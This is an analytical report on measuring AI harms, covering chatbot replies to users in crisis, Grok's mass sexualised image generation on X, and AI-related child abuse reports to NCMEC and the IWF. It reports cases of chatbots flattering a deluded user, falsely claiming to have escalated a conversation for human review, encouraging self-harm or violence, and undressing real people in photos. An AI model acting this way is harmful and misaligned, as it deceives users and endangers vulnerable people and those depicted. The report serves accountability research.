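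The share also depends on the period measured, and OpenAI gives only the weekly figure. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people were in crisis every week and 7.8% if they were different people every week. It is presumably somewhere in between.

Surveys avoid the classifier problem, but the available ones measure something much broader. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. Asking a chatbot how to cope with stress is very different from planning suicide, so these surveys don't contradict OpenAI's estimates. Hospital records could help identify serious cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.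 But a rate calculated from those notes would be a share of the hospital's patients, and nobody knows how many ChatGPT users they represent.

### How chatbots replied to people in crisis

A single transcript can show that a safeguard failed, but not how often. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to study the conversation, which was more than a million words long.

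Adler analysed Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT using classifiers that OpenAI had developed and published with MIT. The classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90% (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). The percentages come from a sample of 200 messages (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). If the sample was random, chance would seldom move the first percentage by more than five points.

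This was a good way to check a developer, because OpenAI could hardly object to its own definitions and had no say in which conversation Adler studied. But the 85% needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary conversations, because a chatbot may also agree with nearly everything when it helps someone plan a holiday. OpenAI is well placed to supply that rate, since its part of the MIT research included an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions.

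Adler also found that when Brooks realised ChatGPT had misled him and asked it to report itself, it repeatedly claimed to have sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself and got mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

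OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress. In October, OpenAI's post claimed that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test of long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Adler's analysis can't refute that claim, because it concerns the quality of an older model's replies. It also can't be used to check the 0.07% or 0.15% estimates.

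Moore and colleagues examined many more conversations of this kind. Their 19 participants supplied 391,562 messages, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The team discarded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users have them.

It is much more useful for studying how chatbots respond. After a message with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When people expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by mistake. These percentages come from only 69 suicidal and 82 violent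 messages, and a few people may have written most of those messages.

OpenAI could again reply that its models have improved, because 81% of the chats in the study were with GPT-4o. Another 11.8% were with GPT-5. The team still found flattery and delusions in those chats, but had too little data to compare the two models. OpenAI and Google supported the research with free use of their models, and OpenAI also gave a gift. This support doesn't seem to have biased the findings in OpenAI's favor, since the results for ChatGPT were so bad.

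The 69 confirmed suicidal messages are about 0.018% of all messages in the logs, well below the 0.05% that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT as a whole. The share is probably low because the cut-off was strict and these people sent an enormous number of other messages, not because people in severe delusional crises write about suicide less often than the average user. The share would roughly double if the researchers counted only users' messages.

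People have also donated transcripts from companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. For *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short chats. They added 386 transcripts from an experiment in which 110 people talked weekly to a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, then estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond with advice, questions, comfort, agreement or something else.

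GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, whereas Replika asked questions and offered warmth. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed people fewer and fewer follow-up questions. These findings concern the quality of replies, and they are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT because the experiment used its own chatbot with minimal instructions. The study can't test OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress, because donors chose what to share and the researchers recruited the other participants for an experiment.

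Chu and colleagues' classifier also missed about two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred someone to outside help. Classifiers can undercount good replies as well as harmful ones. An outsider who measured only how often ChatGPT referred people to a crisis line could make the chatbot look much worse than it was.

### GPT-5 and the model before it

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, and found that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies. This seems to contradict the findings of OpenAI's clinicians, who rated GPT-5 as considerably better than GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time.

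Both findings could be right, because OpenAI and CCDH probably tested different versions of GPT-5. CCDH published its report on 14 October 2025 (MLex, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*, 2025), only eleven days after OpenAI's update, so most or all of its testing probably involved the August version. If that version was worse than GPT-4o, part of OpenAI's 65% to 80% improvement made up for a decline that OpenAI had caused in August.

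OpenAI's results are consistent with GPT-5 having started out worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. The October version of GPT-5 improved by 65% to 80% on the August version, but by only 39% to 52% on GPT-4o. This evidence is weak, however, because the first comparison used real traffic and the second used difficult conversations. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing scores for all three models on the same test.

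The 99% also depends on CCDH's debatable view that inviting the user to keep talking is a fault. It clearly is a fault when a chatbot offers to add detail to harmful instructions. But Chu and colleagues treat follow-up questions as a possible safeguard, and worry when GPT-4.1 asks fewer of them. A therapist would probably also want to ask a suicidal person another question. Whether the invitation does harm depends on what the chatbot offers to discuss next.

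CCDH attributes the harmful replies to "safe completion", a method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in which the model tries to give a safe partial answer where an older model might have refused. That explanation is plausible, but CCDH compared two models that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of one method. CCDH also used the results to call for European regulators to intervene, so it had an interest in the outcome. Its test measures the quality of replies to 120 prompts, not how many people send such prompts.

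### Court records

Lawsuits have made some private conversations public. Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, first used ChatGPT for homework, according to court documents described by PolitiFact. His family said the exchanges became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and he and the chatbot eventually began to say "I love you". He died by suicide in July 2025, aged 23. Wong reported in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* that another lawsuit describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from a manic user within 48 hours.

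These records are evidence about replies in individual cases, and the families' lawyers chose which parts to quote. In February 2026, after a California court combined a number of such cases into one proceeding, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company benefits from that advice, but it is right about the limits of early filings. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of prevalence, since most people in distress never sue.

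Legal cases could produce the best evidence on prevalence, because courts and prosecutors can demand internal documents. In June 2026, several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). An investigator could ask for the classifiers' error rates, the weekly shares before October 2025 and any estimates OpenAI decided not to publish. Outsiders would benefit only if those documents became public.

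### Calls for a trend

Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses Adler's call for fuller disclosure, which appeared in *The New York Times* the day after OpenAI released its estimates. Adler wanted regular figures showing whether the problem was growing or shrinking. Moore and colleagues want companies to publish their classification methods and to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. They also advise scepticism about any percentage based on an AI model's labels, including labels from their own tool.

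If OpenAI published estimates regularly and kept the classifier the same, they could show the trend even if the individual estimates were wrong, as INDEC's figures did in Argentina. In the earlier example, false alarms added about 0.1 percentage points to the apparent share. If the true share doubled from 0.15% to 0.30%, the apparent share would rise from 0.23% to 0.37%. Readers would see a rise of 57% instead of 100%, but they would still know that the problem was getting worse. They would also need to know whether the user base had changed, since ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users in the year after OpenAI's estimates.

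OpenAI's post partly answers these calls by warning that its tools would keep changing, so future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones. The warning is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to publish nothing. Statistical agencies face the same problem whenever they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they can calculate the old and new versions side by side for a while. OpenAI could similarly run its old and new classifiers on the same month of conversations and publish both results, without letting outsiders read any messages.

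## Grok's sexualised images, counted from public posts

Most chatbots reply only in private, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also has a public account on X, the social network xAI owned at the time. Anyone on X could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited image as a reply. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos. Because the replies were public, outsiders could count the images without access to private conversations.

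### What X and xAI said

X had already told European regulators that it had the problem under control. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks. One of X's reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok.

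Requests to Grok surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls after a user prompted it to, but xAI itself stayed silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). X's safety team first responded on 3 January. It blamed users and warned that they could lose their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

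On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement, without mentioning the images. Two or three days later (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers, DW reported. Musk denied knowing of any "naked underage images" from Grok, according to Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*.

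None of these statements gave a number of sexualised images. Outsiders were therefore supplying a missing figure, not checking a published one.

### Who counted, and how

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European non-profit AI Forensics, contains the first large count. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted since 25 December, without filtering them by content. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. The model labelled 53% of the images as showing minimal attire. Bouchaud then checked 100 images by hand and got similar results. A check of that size can reveal a large classifier error but not one of a few percentage points, because sampling error alone can be about ten points. Bouchaud did not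 estimate a total for the whole of X.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of The New York Times used data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images from 1–7 January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

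The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also tested GPT-5, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. By this definition, 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies about three million of the 4.6 million. CCDH identified 101 sampled images as sexualised images of children.

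Two smaller analyses each covered a single day. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts on 5–6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. According to Indicator, Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, gave a far lower rate for 31 December, roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute.

### From 20,000 images to three million

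CCDH's estimate is a good one to work through because its table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, gives the raw counts. The table lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and an estimated total of 3,002,712, which implies that Grok posted about 4,621,300 images altogether. The calculation is:

share = 12,995 / 20,000 = 0.64975

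estimated total = 0.64975 × 4,621,300 ≈ 3.00 million

The formula used earlier to work out sample sizes also gives the margin of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) = 0.0066, or about two-thirds of a percentage point. Multiplying this by 4,621,300 gives about 31,000 images, so the total should lie between 2.97 and 3.03 million if the classifier made no mistakes.

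But the classifier's mistakes matter much more than chance. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). An F1 score combines a classifier's sensitivity with the share of its flags that are correct, so different mixtures of error can produce the same score. The true share of sexualised images would be about 72% if GPT-4.1-mini's only errors were missed images, and about 59% if its only errors were false alarms. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million, a range about ten times as wide as the one from chance. If the two kinds of error were equally common, they would cancel out and the 65% estimate would be right.

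A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed" sample. But CCDH's table describes the analysis as AI-assisted, and Red Hot Cyber mentions a manual check only for the images of children, so people may not have checked all 20,000 images. Even so, no plausible error rate would bring the total close to a level that X could call low.

### Why the number of children is much less certain

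The same calculation gives an estimate of 23,338 images of apparent children on X, with each of the 101 in the sample representing about 231. By chance, a sample of this size could easily have contained between 81 and 121 such images, so the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. That margin is 19% either way, compared with 1% for sexualised images as a whole.

CCDH's staff checked every image the classifier had labelled as showing a child, to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. This removes most false positives but doesn't find children the classifier mistook for adults. If the classifier missed half of the images of children, the real number would be about 47,000.

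Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially an AI-generated one. Bouchaud's classifier put the median apparent age of the women in Grok's images at 22.5, which means many looked close to the boundary between teenager and adult. If its age estimates were all two years too high or too low, the number of children counted could change considerably, while the 65% figure would hardly change.

Bouchaud's own results varied widely with the method. Gemini judged that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger, a category that includes some adults. Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young children. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's rate, and would give about 6,900 images if applied to CCDH's total. Chance can't explain such a large difference, but the two samples mostly cover different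 days, and CCDH's definition also included sexual poses.

Some later accounts omit the uncertainty. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of CCDH's range, not its minimum, and CCDH counted sexualised images, including swimwear, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Reports to the US clearing house for such material are a different measure. The counts also don't directly contradict Musk's denial, which concerned only naked images. However, Bouchaud records that Grok complied with an explicitly sexual request about a photo of an apparent teenager.

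### Why the estimates differ

| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| Oh | 5–6 Jan | 24 hours of posts | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 6,700 an hour |

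Much of the disagreement comes from who was counted. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images (0.53 × 0.81). That is close to the Times's 41%, even though the two counts used different classifiers and covered mostly different days.

If the same 81% applied to CCDH's sexualised images, about 53% of all images would be sexualised images of women, still 12 percentage points above the Times's figure. Different definitions of "sexualised" probably explain most of the remaining gap. CCDH counted images of anyone in swimwear, whereas the Times used a model to classify images as sexual. The Times article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which may well not have flagged some ordinary bikini pictures. The Times also described its estimate as conservative.

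The totals behind the percentages agree fairly well. CCDH's period includes two extra days from before the surge, so it makes sense that its total of 4.6 million is only slightly above the Times's 4.4 million. Oh's hourly figure equals about 161,000 images a day, compared with a daily average of 200,000 for the Times and 273,000 for CCDH, but a single day can differ a lot from the average of a surge. Copyleaks counted only non-consensual images in the stream it observed, which was probably a small part of what Grok posted.

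None of the larger counts measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its three million images could include pictures of invented people and of people who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. This suggests that strangers made many of the image requests, although the 95% figure covers all kinds of requests to Grok.

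*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women. Because the collection contains only abusive requests, it can't show what share of all requests are abusive.

The counts had no proper control case, such as a similar image generator with audited figures. The closest substitute is a later measurement of Grok itself. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that the share of images with minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A classifier that labelled images as minimal attire regardless of their content would not have registered such a drop.

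AI Forensics interprets the fall as a sign of new safeguards, which is likely but not certain. Paying users made 22% of the images before X's restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. They may have asked for different things than non-paying users did, perhaps because their accounts were easier to trace.

### Testing the announced restrictions

Journalists could test X's announcement of 14 January by sending Grok a few requests, but the results depended on exactly what X had promised and where they tested it. As Gizmodo noted, X had different rules for people who tagged Grok's account and people who used the Grok tab. X's promise to block sexualised images also applied only in places where they are illegal.

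On the evening of the announcement, a subscriber got Grok to post a picture of a woman in a bikini. Molla writes in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* that this did not breach the new rule, because the woman did not appear to be real. Molla then edited the picture without a paid account, which contradicted the claim X had just repeated that only subscribers could edit images.

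Over the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Grok app and website continued to make sexual images in private. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still use the app to make images of real people in revealing clothing (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*). This shows how little the announcement covered, but X may not have broken its word, because its promise for the app applied only where such images were illegal.

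Later checks examined what Grok still hosted rather than what it would make. After an NBC report in April, X said it prohibits users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes. WIRED later found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, and the material disappeared soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. A rule against making such images does not prove that a filter blocks them, though X's wording made the two easy to confuse.

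A single forbidden image, like a single transcript, shows that a safeguard failed but not how often, and a few blocked requests show even less. To estimate a failure rate, journalists would have had to send hundreds of requests like those ordinary users make, deliberately trying to produce many abusive images. AI Forensics avoided this problem by counting images that real users had obtained, though only from Grok's public account.

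### What the public posts could not show

The largest gap in counts of public posts is private use. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok from outside X and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the public replies. The brief doesn't indicate that these conversations were a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for private use as a whole. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, reported that people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Some users may have moved to the app after X restricted the public account, and their move would look like an improvement in a count of public posts.

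Public images also don't show how often Grok refused. Three million sexualised images could have come from slightly more than three million requests if Grok refused almost none, or from thirty million if it refused nine out of ten. The first would mean that Grok had almost no safeguards, and the second that it had moderately good ones but faced enormous demand. The only estimate comes from a person who worked on Grok's image generator, who told the Post that requests to undress someone were already common in spring 2025 and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one person's impression from before the surge, but it is believable because users got what they wanted so easily. Outsiders could have made a better estimate by matching public requests to Grok's replies, since Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of them asking for images.

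A count of public posts also misses deleted ones. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. Someone who started collecting that day would have missed most of them and might have concluded that the problem had always been small. Even where X had removed the post, the image often stayed online at its direct address, so counting deleted posts would overstate how many images X had removed.

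Former employees told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also said that xAI's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. X's main defence against child abuse material was to compare images with a database of known ones, and a newly edited photo would not match any of them. If that account is accurate, X may not have had a reliable count of its own to publish.

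Regulators can demand X's internal records. The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, and the Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December. Ofcom, the British regulator, has been using its legal powers to gather evidence since January, and in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Neither regulator has published its own count of Grok's images.

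### The legal risks of counting and testing

Researchers could read Grok's posts freely, but X restricts bulk collection. Its terms of service forbid scraping without its written permission, and it decides who may use its API, the official channel for outside software. Analytics companies such as Tweet Binder usually get posts through that API. The totals of 4.4 and 4.6 million therefore depended on access that X could withdraw, whereas Argentina's government had no control over supermarket websites.

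X has used both courts and technical barriers against researchers. It sued CCDH in 2023 over how the group collected data showing a rise in hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but X's appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimates. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the research group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its work on AI-generated sexual images made without consent. Defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit takes money and time, which may deter a small group from doing another count.

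The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and the European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for failing to do so. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The US government, by contrast, has pressed Europe to enforce the Act less strictly. In late December 2025, days before the surge in Grok images, it also announced visa restrictions on five people who work on online hate and disinformation or platform regulation, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed.

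One proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise by AI developers not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and report their findings responsibly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by AI Observatory co-lead Shayne Longpre and colleagues, sets out the idea. It would help the journalists who retested Grok, since asking a chatbot for forbidden images usually breaks its terms of use. It would help the people who counted public posts only if X, the platform, made a similar promise about scraping.

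A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal law. In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, even for research. CCDH took precautions to avoid such material, and AI Forensics passed suspected cases to French regulators and an authorised reporting service. Testing for the most serious outputs is therefore riskiest for independent researchers, unless the law exempts them.

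## Reports of AI-related child abuse material in the United States

Outsiders who test whether a model will make sexual images of children risk prosecution, but in the United States they can consult a national register of reports. Federal law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Some developers also publish how many reports they file, so anyone can compare their counts with NCMEC's.

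Companies must report child abuse material once they become aware of it, but they don't have to scan for it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but just over 300 filed reports in 2025. Five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the reports.

### From 4,700 reports to 1.5 million

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* records 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, the latest full year. Reports rose more than twentyfold from 2024 to 2025, but the number of AI-made abuse images did not, and for months journalists and politicians had no way to know this.

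In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. In January 2026 Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* revealed that Amazon's reports concerned data gathered to train its models. Amazon said that none of the material was AI-generated. Pfefferkorn pointed out the same day, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that at least 78% of the "AI-related" reports from those six months therefore involved no AI-generated material.

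Amazon trains its models partly on material from the public web. Before training, its software compares this material with a database of known abuse images, using hashes, short codes that work like fingerprints. A strict comparison finds only close copies, so Amazon used a loose one to avoid missing anything, then removed and reported whatever matched.

The January explanation was also mostly wrong. In an April letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) wrote that it had filed 1,098,047 of these reports in 2025 and that human review had confirmed only 4,376. It retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. The public had first thought the reports were of AI-generated images, and then of known images of real victims, but nearly all of them were of neither.

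Amazon's scanner checked billions of items, according to the company's transparency report for 2025. If that means two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one item in 1,800, which is not an especially high error rate. But abuse images were so rare in the data that there were still 250 false alarms for every real case. Rarity also makes it difficult to estimate how many ChatGPT users are suicidal.

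Outsiders cannot confirm the 99.6% from the register, because Amazon's original reports contained neither the files nor their hashes. An Amazon representative had also told NCMEC that the company designed its systems not to keep information about the underlying content, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon's letter does not explain how its staff later reviewed more than a million items. The company benefits from a low number of confirmed images, although admitting that it had sent NCMEC a million useless reports reflected badly on it.

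### What one checkbox covers

The misunderstanding lasted so long partly because the CyberTipline form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for very different events. NCMEC did not break down the 2025 total until March 2026, in *The Work Never Stops*.

| Kind of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of training data | 1.1 million |
| Material in other training data | Over 12,000 |
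| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to make abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Users submitting or altering an abuse file, no text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | Over 3,000 |
| Use of AI unclear | Over 133,000 |

A file found in training data reflects what is on the web and what the company's scanner detects, and there is usually no user to identify. An upload is evidence that someone had an abuse image and gave it to an AI system, but the system may have refused to do anything with it. If a model generated the image, its safeguards failed. But the 7,000 reports in that row also include people who only possessed AI-made images, which may have come from another company's model.

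The 145,000 reports without text prompts are the hardest to interpret. NCMEC's wording on its AI page suggests that companies left the prompts out of their reports. If so, nobody reading the reports can tell what the user wanted. NCMEC seems too confident in adding these reports to the two rows above them and describing the total of 182,000 as reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material.

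Excluding Amazon's training-data reports, NCMEC received about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025, six times the 2024 total. The true growth may have been larger, because the 2024 total may include the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year. If it includes all of them, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. That may be right about images that models generate, but other AI-related reports rose steeply.

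Companies also failed to label a lot of AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000. The staff's labels are the closest the register has to an independent measurement, though NCMEC can label only the material it receives.

### Developers' counts against the register

Developers' counts agree with NCMEC's where both are available. OpenAI published a count of 75,027 reports for the first half of 2025, and the Times's breakdown of the NCMEC data attributed 75,000 to the company. In a letter to the Senate, xAI's Fernández (2026) reported over 135,000 for 2025, the same as NCMEC's figure. Amazon's count of 1,098,047 rounds to NCMEC's 1.1 million.

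This is good evidence that the companies filed as many reports as they claimed, but it isn't good evidence that they found most of the abuse, because both sides are counting the same reports.

Even growth is hard to measure, as OpenAI's figures show. OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and 79 times as many in the first half of 2025. The count then rose another 69%, to 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But the 947 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, more than three each, whereas later reports cover about one each. The amount of content reported therefore rose 23-fold in the first year, much less than the number of reports. OpenAI probably began to split its findings into more reports.

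Neither unit is a count of offenders. OpenAI may file several reports about one person or image, and its report count includes follow-up reports on serious cases. Its content figures combine uploads of abuse material with requests for it.

xAI filed over 127,000 reports in 2026 by 22 April, about three times its daily rate in 2025. The period includes the weeks when Grok was undressing people on X, so more abuse is a plausible cause. But xAI had also rebuilt its reporting system, and by 10 January it had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users after NCMEC complained that they lacked detail. Fernández does not say whether the new total includes any of these resubmissions.

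Anthropic's 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026 are about an eighth of OpenAI's, but neither company publishes the number of uploads or requests it checked, so the gap is weak evidence of whose safeguards are better. Google's reports can't be compared because it does not say how many involve AI.

### Why a company that searches harder looks worse

Suppose two chatbots each receive 1,000 abusive uploads a month. One company scans every upload, catches 90% and files 900 reports. The other waits for complaints and files 20. Ranked by reports, the first chatbot would seem 45 times as dangerous, even though both receive the same number of abusive uploads and the second company misses nearly all of them.

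Something like this happened to Amazon. MediaPost reported that other large companies had collectively filed only "a handful" of training-data reports, but NCMEC's later breakdown gives over 12,000 apart from Amazon's. A company with few reports might have cleaner data, a stricter matching threshold or no scanner, and the register doesn't show which.

The next change in Amazon's count will be just as misleading. Its staff now check matches by hand before filing reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. If the scanner performs as it did in 2025, these checks alone would cut Amazon's reports by more than 99% without removing any abuse images from the web. xAI has started to include image-generation prompts in its reports, which could also move thousands of cases from one NCMEC category to another.

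New legal duties can change the number of reports even more. After Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking, these reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the new duty and considers the later figure more realistic.

Some developers may not appear in the register. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) has asked NCMEC which companies still do not report after NCMEC contacted them, and which of those run AI platforms that other companies' reports mention. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no company is in a position to report what they generate.

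NCMEC also has ties to the companies. Amazon has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in computing credits. There is no sign that this softened NCMEC's severe public criticism of Amazon. The more serious limitation is that companies decide what to look for and what to send to NCMEC.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's own searches

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) search for abuse material themselves, so a developer cannot lower the IWF's count by switching off its own scanner. They assess what they find under UK law, which treats an AI image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to look like one.

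The IWF confirmed 4,586 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded (IWF, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*). It also found 3,443 AI videos, up from 13 the year before (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310 images, which *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) compares with 4,512 in all of 2025. The rise would be 38% instead of 40% if measured against the annual figure of 4,586.

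How fast the problem grew in 2025 depends on what one counts:

- Reports containing realistic AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).
- Images and videos together rose by only 14%, to 8,029, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).
- Images alone apparently fell by about a third. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies about 7,040 items in 2024, and only 13 of those were videos.

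The image count is volatile because some people generate large sets showing the same child, so one discovery can add many files. The surge in early 2026 also looks larger because the 2025 count was low. Still, 6,310 images in six months is well above the 2024 average of about 3,500 per half-year, so the rise is probably more than a recovery from one low year.

IWF's counts also depend on search effort. More analysts, or a lead to a new forum, would produce more finds even if the amount of material stayed the same. Analysts also mistake some AI images for real ones, since they often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim. This undercount could grow as models improve. IWF campaigns for tighter laws on AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise the most alarming figures, but it also publishes the 1% figure.

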